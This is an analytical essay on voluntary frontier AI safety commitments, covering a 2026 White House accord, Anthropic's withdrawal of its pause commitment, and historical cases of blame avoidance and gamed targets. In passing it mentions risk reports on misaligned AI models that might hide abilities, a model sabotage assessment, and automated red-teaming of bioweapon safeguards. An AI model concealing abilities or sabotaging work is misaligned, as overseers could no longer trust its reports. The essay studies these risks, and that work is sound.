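The auditor applies a much weaker standard. It must assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", a phrase that Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes from the text. The company decides what it intends, so an auditor could truthfully report that a feeble control works as designed. The second layer asks companies to "empower" an internal team. The 2023 commitments used the same verb, and only two of the 16 companies had shown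 that they had done it. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the accord contains no capability thresholds or promise to stop.

At signing, the accord also had no deadline, penalty or enforcer. Trump called it "morally binding", so in practice a company that breaks it risks its reputation and perhaps the president's goodwill. That goodwill may matter a lot to companies that depend on federal policy, but it isn't tied to any particular breach. Trump told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. He may be right, but the accord's third layer requires each company to hire somebody to do much the same thing.

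The signatories presented the accord as a first step. Zuckerberg told reporters "this is a start", according to Duball, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called it "a start". Basu interpreted Sacks as treating the work as finished. The text allows both views because the signatories agreed only that over time it "may make sense" to turn the steps into laws or regulations. Amodei, who wants stronger rules, and Trump, who has resisted them, could therefore both sign it. This is a good example of strategic ambiguity, although the public statements don't show whether anyone chose the wording for that purpose.

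Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, doubted that self-policing could work and argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks.

To follow up on the accord, Trump announced a task force on 4 October called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force had adopted a charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

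On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. The table follows *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). SpaceX now appears in place of xAI, which it owns.

| What each company will do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and schedule for its technical controls | End of December 2026 |
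| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| "Aim to" convene a board committee that checks compliance | End of January 2027 |

The dates make the accord easier to check, at least on paper. If a company has no auditor on 1 January, it has missed a deadline. But the milestones don't require a company to name its auditor or publish the findings, and they set no deadline for finishing an audit. Companies also set the "minimum internal standards" themselves, so a company could meet that deadline with very low ones.

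The firm deadlines mostly cover steps that a company can easily take, such as hiring a firm or announcing a plan. This fits the earlier model of wording, in which companies accept exact promises when they are nearly certain to keep them. The board meeting fits less well. Companies only "will aim to" hold it by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Immature science can't explain the weaker wording, because companies can schedule a meeting without solving any scientific problem, but some may need time to find independent directors.

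### Whether loose pledges lead to firmer ones

Defenders of loose pledges can reply that judging each text alone is unfair. A government may only be able to get a vague promise this year, but that promise makes it easier to ask for an exact one next year, and companies that have signed something find it awkward to reject the principle later. The accord gained dates about nine weeks after the signing, which gives this view some support.

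The 2023 White House commitments covered testing and reporting but did not require risk thresholds. Ten months later, companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to set thresholds and to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris. METR had counted twelve company frameworks by December 2025. California and the EU now have legal duties based on such frameworks.

Not all twelve frameworks resulted from the Seoul commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its first version a few days before the Seoul summit. But several other signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published theirs in or around February 2025, when the deadline arrived, and xAI produced a draft that month. Without the commitments, some of these companies might have waited another year, or until a law required them to publish.

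Publishing a framework was the only promise in the Seoul text with a date, and anyone could see whether a company had done it. Ten of the original sixteen signatories appear in METR's count, which is a decent result for a voluntary pledge. The promise about what the frameworks should contain was much looser, and companies did much worse on it. None of those that Stelling and colleagues scored reached 25% for stating how much risk it accepts. Linos and Pegram's research would lead us to expect this pattern, but this is only one case, and stating a risk limit is harder than publishing a document, so the wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

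The summits after Seoul suggest that pledges don't generally get firmer over time. Governments at Paris and New Delhi could have built on the Seoul text by asking for numerical thresholds or outside audits, but they produced broad statements instead. The 2026 accord goes further than Seoul by adding auditors and board oversight, but it omits Seoul's promise not to develop a model whose risks a company can't control.

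A loose pledge therefore seems most useful when it commits the signatories to produce something specific by a fixed date. Wang and colleagues recommend a low-effort version of this, in which each company reports publicly on what it has done under each commitment within about six months of signing. For the accord, that would mean reports by the end of March 2027, and outsiders could at least read who had audited each company and what the auditor had found.

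## Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment as a test of the explanations

In 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training or releasing a model if the required safeguards weren't ready. It withdrew that promise on 24 February 2026. This is the best-documented revision of any company's safety framework. Anthropic has published every version and explained the change at length, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has defended the change in detail. The evidence is sufficient to compare blame avoidance and strategic ambiguity with four rival explanations: competition, uncertainty about measuring risk, learning from experience, and legal exposure.

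### The pause commitment before 2026

Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, before any other company had a safety framework. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and matched them to what a model could do. If a model was going to reach a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, quotes the company's description of the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept risks "below acceptable levels".

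The commitment always had an exception. In 2023 Anthropic limited it to an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception considerably, allowing itself to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund point out that this wider exception was in a footnote.

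Anthropic had also loosened other provisions before 2026, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The first version contained exact figures for testing, including a sixfold safety buffer between current models and a threshold. In 2024 Anthropic replaced these with general requirements, saying that the science wasn't mature enough to support a precise buffer. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders.

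### What version 3.0 put in its place

In version 3.0, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still commits to keeping or improving its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. For more capable models, it had planned to require itself to have security strong enough to stop theft by states, but this is now a recommendation for the industry. So is making a "strong argument" that a model which dramatically speeds up research won't cause a catastrophe.

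Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor has strong safeguards. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams.

The old policy also took competitors into account, so the main difference is what Anthropic must do when it doesn't know enough about them.

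| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Policy from October 2024 | Version 3.0, for highly capable models |
|---|---|---|
| None will soon have a comparable model | Pause until safeguards are ready | Delay while the lead lasts |
| All have strong safeguards | Pause until safeguards are ready | Delay until it matches them |
| One is passing the threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards | No duty to delay |
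| Too little to tell | Pause until safeguards are ready | No duty to delay |

The last row may matter most, because Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. If another company keeps its safeguards secret, Anthropic's duty to delay is therefore less likely to apply.

Anthropic also added a commitment to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, estimating the overall risk from its models and explaining whether their benefits justify it. It must acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, even if they add little to the risks from rivals' models. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparisons with rivals, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must also approve the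 report.

Anthropic had to obtain outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covered a highly capable model and Anthropic had redacted the public version so heavily that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. At least one independent reviewer would then see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment.

The last addition was a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on and that are explicitly not "hard commitments". The new promises are weaker than the old pause promise, but some are easier to check. Anyone can see whether a Risk Report appears within six months, whereas an outsider could seldom have proved that a pause was due, because Anthropic itself judged whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards were adequate.

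### The competition argument

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. It says that if it paused while less careful companies went ahead, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

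This argument depends on whether a pause would add more risk from rivals than it removes from Anthropic's own model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic's next model would add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. Pausing for a year would remove that risk, but it might raise the risk from rivals by 3 points because the most careful developer had fallen behind. The overall chance of a catastrophe would then be 1 point higher than without the pause. If the risk from rivals rose by only 1 point, the pause would reduce the overall chance by 1 point. Nobody can measure these effects well, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to believe that falling behind would do a lot of harm.

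A concession by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, weakens the argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that a company can draw rivals toward better safety practices by setting an example, to some extent even when it isn't the leader. He also accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that if good practices can spread from second place, racing for first isn't a good trade-off.

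The competition argument is strongest against a long pause, because a company might lose its position over a year but probably not over a few weeks. Anthropic could, for example, have promised to pause for up to 60 days and then publish its reasons for continuing or stopping. Competition is therefore a good reason to limit the length of a promised pause, but a weaker reason not to promise any pause when rivals' safeguards are unknown.

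### The other reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic (2026) also said that thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

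Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. It is hard for a company to persuade them when it can't say whether its model is dangerous, and Anthropic added that US politics had turned against regulation. Anthropic also said that one company might not be able to build some of the safeguards needed for later models. It cited a RAND report which found that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

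Karnofsky says he had been pushing for this change since February 2025. He says the policy was mainly meant to make companies work harder on safeguards and to give governments practices they could later require, not to bring about a unilateral pause. He thinks it did this well for ASL-3, where the goal was difficult but achievable, and badly for later levels. Staff, he says, could see no realistic way to secure a model against states within a couple of years, so they could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

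Karnofsky also describes a perverse incentive. Declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could have forced Anthropic to pause, so there was strong pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. The problem is plausible, but Anthropic could have kept the pause and asked an outside body to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, although it says that no well-established organization does this kind of review.

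Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is defending his own project, so his account isn't independent. It is still useful because parts of it embarrass the company, including his admission that its policy put pressure on its risk assessments.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics say Anthropic broke an unconditional promise. Some recall employees telling them that the policy bound the company in advance, and say people chose jobs partly because of the policy. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for that impression.

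Anthropic's defenders reply that the policy was always open to revision and always had an exception. Karnofsky's 2024 primer on if-then commitments suggested an escape clause for cases where a less careful developer was close to building a more capable model.

Both sides overstate their case. The promise was conditional, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic passed one of its thresholds without the required safeguards while the promise was in force. Anthropic withdrew the promise before having to act on it. But the exception doesn't justify the withdrawal, because Anthropic didn't claim that a reckless rival had triggered it, and wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It relied instead on its general right to revise the policy, and a promise about a future emergency is worth much less if the company can withdraw it as the emergency approaches.

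Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the update but came to see it more favorably. They argue that Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the promise and used the exception, or dropped the promise and explained why. Using the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They prefer the open withdrawal, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. But they think Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models.

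They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reporting. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both put competitor clauses in their frameworks in 2025, before Anthropic did.

### Revisions after version 3.0

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, strengthening it in some respects and weakening it in others. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, says the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when rivals' behavior doesn't require it to. This wording leaves the decision to Anthropic, which could keep the promise by seriously considering a pause and then deciding against it.

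Anthropic also gave outsiders more power. Since late April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. In July, however, Anthropic stopped promising to show the complete reports to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees now see them, while other cleared staff get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited sensitive information and its growth as reasons. The change means fewer people could notice if the public version were misleading.

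Anthropic made its threshold for automating AI research much more detailed. In February it had described the threshold as compressing two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It also crosses the threshold if overall AI progress has doubled in speed, or is about to, for reasons that plausibly include automated research.

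Anthropic gives an example of the arithmetic. Suppose that in a normal year the computing power used for AI triples and algorithms become three times as efficient:

> Normal year: 3 × 3 = 9 times the effective computing power
>
> Double the rate of progress: 9 × 9 = 81 times in one year

Progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. The second condition isn't met if AI tools only keep progress steady while other sources of progress slow down, however much research the tools do. This condition may delay when a model counts as highly capable.

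The Roadmap has produced at least one clear result. In February Anthropic set a goal of developing, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that could find ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty program. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September. The goal had a date, a measure and a planned report. But Anthropic graded the result itself, and the main consequence of missing the goal would have been embarrassment.

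The Risk Reports have also become substantial. More than 60 pages of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concern the danger of misaligned models. Anthropic breaks its argument into eight claims and lists ways they could be wrong, such as models having stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes. This lets critics dispute a particular claim, which most frameworks don't allow.

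### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What we should see | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Costly safeguards depend on rivals, while affordable ones stay | This happened |
| Uncertain measurement | Tests and thresholds loosen, but a duty to pause could remain | Anthropic removed the duty and later made a threshold more detailed |
| Learning from experience | Changes follow from rules the company has tried | True of testing and ASL-3, less so of pausing |
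| Legal exposure | The company limits promises that a regulator could enforce | Anthropic had already written a separate legal document |
| Strategic ambiguity | The company keeps pause wording that people can read in different ways | It withdrew the promise openly, then added softer wording |
| Blame avoidance | Promises that outsiders could catch it breaking loosen, preferably quietly | They loosened, but publicly |

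Competition best explains which commitments changed. Anthropic kept the safeguards it could already manage and stopped promising those that might make it fall behind. But it would have written nearly the same policy whether it wanted to preserve its safety research, as it argued publicly, or to protect its revenue. Whether Anthropic sought rules that would bind every developer, itself included, helps distinguish these motives. In March 2026, Williams and Freund thought it was doing less to secure such rules than its own argument required. In June, Amodei conceded that measures such as transparency laws "are not enough", and in November he proposed legislation covering risk assessments, audits and the pace of development. This makes the public argument more believable, though proposing a law is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing.

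Uncertainty about measurement explains part of the change. It is a good reason to stop relying on a fixed test score, but Anthropic could instead have promised to pause whenever it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Because the tests are so ambiguous, that would probably have meant pausing often. Measurement problems therefore made the old promise harder to keep, and competition made Anthropic less willing to accept frequent pauses.

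There is also some evidence that Anthropic was learning from experience. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one set of tests three days late and had failed to design another around the required buffer. It responded by extending the interval between tests from three months to six and concluded that it needed "more flexibility". A company that only wanted to avoid blame would be unlikely to publish these failures. But Anthropic could have kept the three-month interval and allowed a short grace period, so the lesson it drew was also convenient. It had no similar experience with the pause commitment, since there is no public record of the policy ever forcing a pause.

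Legal exposure looks like a weak explanation for version 3.0. California now requires companies to follow their published frameworks, but Anthropic had already put its statutory duties in a separate document. Karnofsky also says he began pushing for the change about eleven months before the law took effect. The law could still have affected the timing or the final wording.

Strategic ambiguity explains the old policy better than the new one. In the old policy, safety-minded readers could take the main text as a firm promise, while anyone worried about reckless rivals could find reassurance in the footnote. Anthropic says it considered defining its higher safeguards so that compliance would be easy, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. That option would have appealed to a company trying to keep every audience happy, but Anthropic instead told its most safety-minded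 supporters the unwelcome news that it was removing the pause commitment. The later phrase "would strongly consider pausing" brings back some of the ambiguity.

### How far blame avoidance explains the change

The best evidence for blame avoidance is the timing of a smaller change. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risk of misaligned goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out was getting harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later it removed the threshold and kept only a higher one. The exclusion of insiders in May 2025 fits the same pattern, since in both cases Anthropic eased a requirement around the time it might have had to meet it.

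However, on 10 February Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model, which covered much of the same material. Removing the threshold therefore saved Anthropic little work. It mainly spared the company possible criticism for crossing the threshold and failing to do what it had promised.

Anthropic became more exposed to other accusations. If the company admits in a Risk Report that its model poses a significant risk and releases it anyway, critics can quote the admission as evidence of negligence. Version 3.0 also names the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer as the decision-makers, which makes responsibility easier to trace. As with OpenAI's competitor clause, the promise to admit the risk publicly weakens the protection from blame that a comparison with rivals offers.

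The heavy criticism does not rule out blame avoidance, because accepting some blame in February could have been a way to avoid more later. A company that expects not to keep a promise may do better to withdraw it early than to break it during a crisis. Karnofsky argued that a last-minute change would have sent a worse signal.

The unexplained revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind fit blame avoidance better, because a quiet edit gives critics less to respond to. But Anthropic may have had less opportunity to make its change quietly, because its staff and the wider AI safety community read its policy closely and many of them cared about the pause. Its openness may therefore reflect this scrutiny as much as its motives.

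Anthropic's more precise wording is also weak evidence against blame avoidance. Under the model of wording described earlier, a company accepts exact promises when it expects to keep them or when breaking them would do it little harm. Anthropic's most exact promises are now to publish reports and meet goals that it grades itself. It made the threshold for automating AI research more detailed, but crossing that threshold no longer automatically triggers a pause.

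Blame avoidance probably contributed to the removal, but competition probably contributed more. One case can't show how much each mattered, because the pressures increased together. By early 2026, models were nearing the higher thresholds, rivals had loosened their own promises, and the California law had just taken effect. The case is evidence against the view that companies loosen promises only in secret. If the first internal drafts from 2025 kept a pause that didn't depend on rivals, comments on those drafts might show whether researchers, executives or lawyers asked for its removal, and why, which would help separate the causes.

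### The delay of November 2026

Nine months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic delayed its next-generation model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company pushed back training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, while Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a delay to the model's release. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic could extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

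Anthropic evidently didn't need a pause commitment in order to pause. The six-week delay also counts against a strong version of the competition argument, in which no leading company can slow down alone. But six weeks is much easier to bear than the pause of several years that Karnofsky feared the old policy might require.

Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month, and its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence. But the earlier discussion of strategic ambiguity assumed that investors would dislike a pause, and these investors may have seen it as a sign of competence or cared more about other news.

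The delay has a minimum length but no public test for ending it. Nolan reports that it came as Anthropic faced mounting criticism from AI safety researchers, including a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, so a wish to answer critics could explain the delay as well as caution could. Anthropic's decision in January will be more informative. If it extends the delay while rivals release stronger models, competition will look less important than its own argument in February implied. If it resumes, outsiders will need to know what it achieved in those six weeks to judge whether it did so for safety reasons or because the minimum period had ended.

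## When avoiding blame leads to exact rules

People may also adopt numbers and fixed procedures to avoid blame. An official who followed an exact rule can answer critics by pointing to it instead of having to defend their own judgment. Whether people prefer vague or exact wording therefore depends on whether they are more afraid of being accused of breaking a promise or of being careless.

The earlier model of wording covered only broken promises, and in its basic case the vague version was worth 11 points more than the exact one. Suppose there is also a 5% chance of a serious accident, after which critics have a 60% chance of persuading people that the company was negligent. If the company had an exact rule and followed it, as it does 80% of the time, the critics' chance falls to 20%.

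> Value of the defense = 0.05 × 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.2) × loss = 0.016 × loss

The exact version is then better if the company would lose more than about 690 from being found negligent, nearly seven times its loss from a proven broken promise. These numbers are also invented, but the formula implies that people should want exact rules when accidents or disputes are likely, when they nearly always comply, and when critics accept compliance as a defense.

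### Giving up the power to choose

The purest case is the strategy of "stop me before I kill again", in which politicians surrender their own discretion. Weaver argued that they will do so even when discretion offers important opportunities to claim credit. Pensions are the main example. From 1935, US Social Security benefits changed only when Congress voted to change them. In 1972 Congress replaced those votes with an automatic formula, according to the Concord Coalition's *History and Future of the Social Security Trust Fund*. Weaver's *Automatic Government* (1988) reports that by the late 1980s, programs making up more than a third of the federal budget had some form of automatic inflation adjustment.

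A legislator who votes on a pension increase has to choose a figure, which pensioners may find too low and taxpayers too high. A formula spares legislators that choice, but they give up a popular vote, which would be puzzling if they mainly wanted credit. They also lose flexibility. Under the old system, Congress could grant a single increase without committing itself to later ones, and the Concord Coalition argues that the new formula ended any hope that economic growth would reduce the program's long-run deficits.

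A pause commitment with an automatic trigger would work similarly for an AI company, since its executives would no longer have to decide whether a profitable model was too dangerous. But a company can repeal its own rule, as Anthropic did. Congress can also repeal a pension formula, but millions of pensioners would notice the loss. A rule that binds its own makers probably lasts longest when repealing it would attract a lot of blame.

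### Procedures as protection

Officials also create fixed procedures for decisions they still have to make. Hood counts this among the policy strategies for avoiding blame. PA Times' *Ambiguity and Accountability* describes the dilemma of public servants who deal directly with citizens. Loose guidance protects them from blame, but it also lets anyone second-guess their judgment, so they write standard procedures or have their superiors write them.

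Procedures that protect the people who follow them may do little for anyone else. The accounting professor Michael Power made this criticism of risk management in a 2004 lecture. LSE's *The Risk Management of Everything*, a briefing on the lecture, describes a growing emphasis on using risk management defensively and on "secondary" risks, mainly threats to an organization's own reputation. Power writes in *Risky business* that almost anything can threaten a reputation, so managing that risk "demands the management of everything". An AI company could keep a complete, dated record of tests and signatures that would help it greatly in a lawsuit, even if the tests missed its model's most dangerous abilities.

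### How the Army Corps of Engineers came to standardize its numbers

The historian Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) contains the best-known account of experts adopting exact rules under attack. It covers the use of cost-benefit analysis, which compares a project's expected benefits with its costs, by the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. The chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis* reports that early in the twentieth century, people usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone. The Corps therefore had little need for standard methods.

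In 1936 Congress passed a law requiring the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before construction could be authorized. The National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004) quotes Porter's description of the law as an effort by Congress "to control its own bad habits". But Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, says the law caused no abrupt change. The committees that oversaw the Corps were made up of members who wanted projects for their own districts, and they seldom looked closely at its calculations.

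The Corps's opponents did look closely. Electricity companies disliked public dams, railroads disliked public waterways, and both sent representatives to congressional hearings, who made the Corps explain its sampling methods, its forecasts of freight and its assumptions about interest rates. The electricity companies complained that its figures ignored how demand for power varies over the day. The opponents rarely won, but they made it very hard for the Corps to defend its discretion.

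A dispute with another agency did even more to encourage exact rules. The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive assigned the project according to whether it would benefit flood control or irrigation more. The agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open fight lasted more than a decade. To prevent more such fights, the agencies moved toward uniform methods, supervised by the Bureau of the Budget and later the courts, and recruited economists to help apply them.

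Porter argues that the Corps worked toward uniform rules because powerful rivals had made its judgment suspect, not simply because engineers like to quantify things. In the interview *The Greatest Number*, Porter and Florin discuss experts who felt forced to accept inflexible rules and would have made exceptions if skeptical outsiders had left them alone. This fits blame avoidance, but it also means that the Corps gave up discretion it could no longer defend, rather than adopting exact methods as a clever way to escape scrutiny.

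### Conditions for exact rules

These cases suggest that people who want to avoid blame will choose exact rules when distrustful outsiders are strong enough to demand explanations, the relevant quantity can be measured, following the rule protects them, and rivals use the same rule. All four conditions held to some extent for the Corps by the 1950s. Cases where one was missing give some idea of which conditions matter, though there are too few to prove much.

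Distrust had little effect in Victorian England, where critics lacked the power to act on it. After serious scandals at insurance firms, the government tried to introduce standard accounting methods. *In Numbers We Trust*, Jerome Ravetz's review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how accountants and actuaries fended this off. They argued that the public should rely on their skill, and that too much openness would cause needless alarm. Regulation continued through informal, private understandings. Critics who ask AI companies about a missing evaluation are in a similar position, because they have no equivalent of the hearings where railroads could make the Corps explain its figures.

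Strong pressure can also fail to produce exact figures when the quantity is hard to measure. After a scandal over deaths in children's heart surgery at a hospital in Bristol, a British minister promised that from 2004 the government would publish death rates adjusted for how ill the patients were. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that the government missed this commitment because of problems in collecting the detailed data. The minister had strong political reasons to publish the rates, so lack of will is an unlikely explanation.

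In the Kings River dispute, the two agencies had no shared rule. Each had its own numbers but couldn't use them as a defense because the other's numbers contradicted them. A shared rule therefore seems to matter mainly because it lets agencies use their numbers to defend themselves against blame. If AI companies each choose their own benchmark, a company that passes its own test has a weak answer to a critic who prefers another company's test.

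When health authorities published surgeons' results, surgeons who complied with the rules had no such protection. In many operations only about 2% of patients die, so a single extra death can make a careful surgeon look bad for a year. Some evidence suggests that surgeons therefore avoided the riskiest patients, who may have had the most to gain, although Bevan and Hood call the English evidence anecdotal. Surgeons couldn't make the figures vague because others published them, but an AI company writes its own framework and can keep its rules vague. If it expects the same blame whether or not it follows those rules, it has little reason to make them exact. Accountants had more protection. Investors may sue an auditor whose favorable opinion turns out to be wrong, which is one reason auditors keep to standard categories of figures and leave out their opinions.

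### What exact targets did to English health care

In 2001 the English health service began publicly rating its hospitals from zero to three stars, and in 2002 it added ambulance services. Bevan and Hood call this system "targets and terror". The ratings depended heavily on a few key targets. The health secretary called the first 12 zero-rated hospitals the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs.

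Reported performance improved. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. In March 2003, almost no patients in England had waited more than a year for planned hospital treatment, compared with 10% of those waiting in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings.

The target was for ambulances to arrive within eight minutes for 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, counted how many of England's 31 services (32 in the first year) met this target. They also counted how many arrived within eight minutes for 75% of less urgent calls, which had no eight-minute target.

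| Services reaching 75% of calls within eight minutes | 2000–01 | 2001–02 | 2002–03 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening calls (key target) | 3 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 26 |
| Other emergency calls (no target) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Some of the improvement was false. If staff record response times honestly, the number of calls should fall fairly smoothly with each extra second beyond the most common times. Some services instead had a spike at eight minutes and very few calls just after it. Inspectors fitted a trend to the calls recorded between 7:01 and 8:00 and used it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00. If the trend predicted 80 calls and the service had recorded only 20, staff had probably changed many of the late times. Inspectors found such "corrections" in about a third of services.

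They also estimated that even the most dramatic corrections added at most 6% to a service's performance. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that much of the improvement was real, since performance had risen by up to 20% since 1999. The estimate covers only altered times, however. Each service also decided which calls counted as life-threatening, and the share of calls classed that way ranged from under 10% to over 50%. But Bevan and Hood say that nobody knows how much of the overall improvement in the health service was genuine.

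Staff could also meet a target honestly and still harm patients it didn't cover. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by canceling and delaying follow-up visits. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

Removing the pressure didn't solve the problem either. Wales had the same ambulance target but didn't publicly shame services that missed it. When its ambulance service fell short, the government lowered the target to 65% and then to 60%, and the service missed those too. The target's exact wording made this drift easy to see but didn't prevent it.

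Checking the data would have been a better answer. England had no systematic audit of the reported figures, even though much of the data came from the organizations being rated. Inspectors had identified the Wiltshire ambulance service as one of the worst offenders, yet between April 2005 and July 2006 its control-room staff changed the response times of nearly 600 life-threatening calls. Officials later redesigned the target. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* reports that the new target was for the right vehicle to arrive within seven minutes.

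### Whether AI risk can be measured well enough

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do and can be set as a test score. A risk threshold limits the probability that the model causes a given harm, for instance to no more than one additional successful mass-casualty attack per century. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that risk thresholds are more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. It recommends that companies use them to help set capability thresholds and, for now, base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

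An example with invented numbers shows why risk thresholds are hard to apply. Suppose experts think that 1 to 10 groups a year will attempt such an attack, and that a model raises each group's chance of success by 0.1 to 10 percentage points.

> Lowest estimate: 1 × 0.001 = 0.001 extra attacks a year
>
> Highest estimate: 10 × 0.1 = 1 extra attack a year

The limit of one attack per century equals 0.01 attacks a year. The estimates range from a tenth of that rate to 100 times it. A company could therefore comply or fail depending on which experts it believed, and it would have a strong reason to believe the optimistic ones. More testing might narrow the range of estimates for how a model affects an attack's chance of success, but it would be little help in estimating how many groups will try.

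Supporters of risk thresholds can reply that even a poor estimate forces a company to state its assumptions, which critics can then challenge, as the railroads challenged the Corps's. Porter's history also suggests that a number can limit discretion without being very accurate, as long as everyone has to calculate it the same way. A regulator could specify the method and require every developer to use it.

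However, an agreed method can still be wrong. Anyone could eventually compare the Corps's freight forecasts with the freight that arrived, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes to correct a risk estimate against. A developer that followed a bad official method would have a defense after a disaster the method had failed to predict. For risks this uncertain, exact rules could be dangerous because of the same protection from blame that makes companies willing to accept them.

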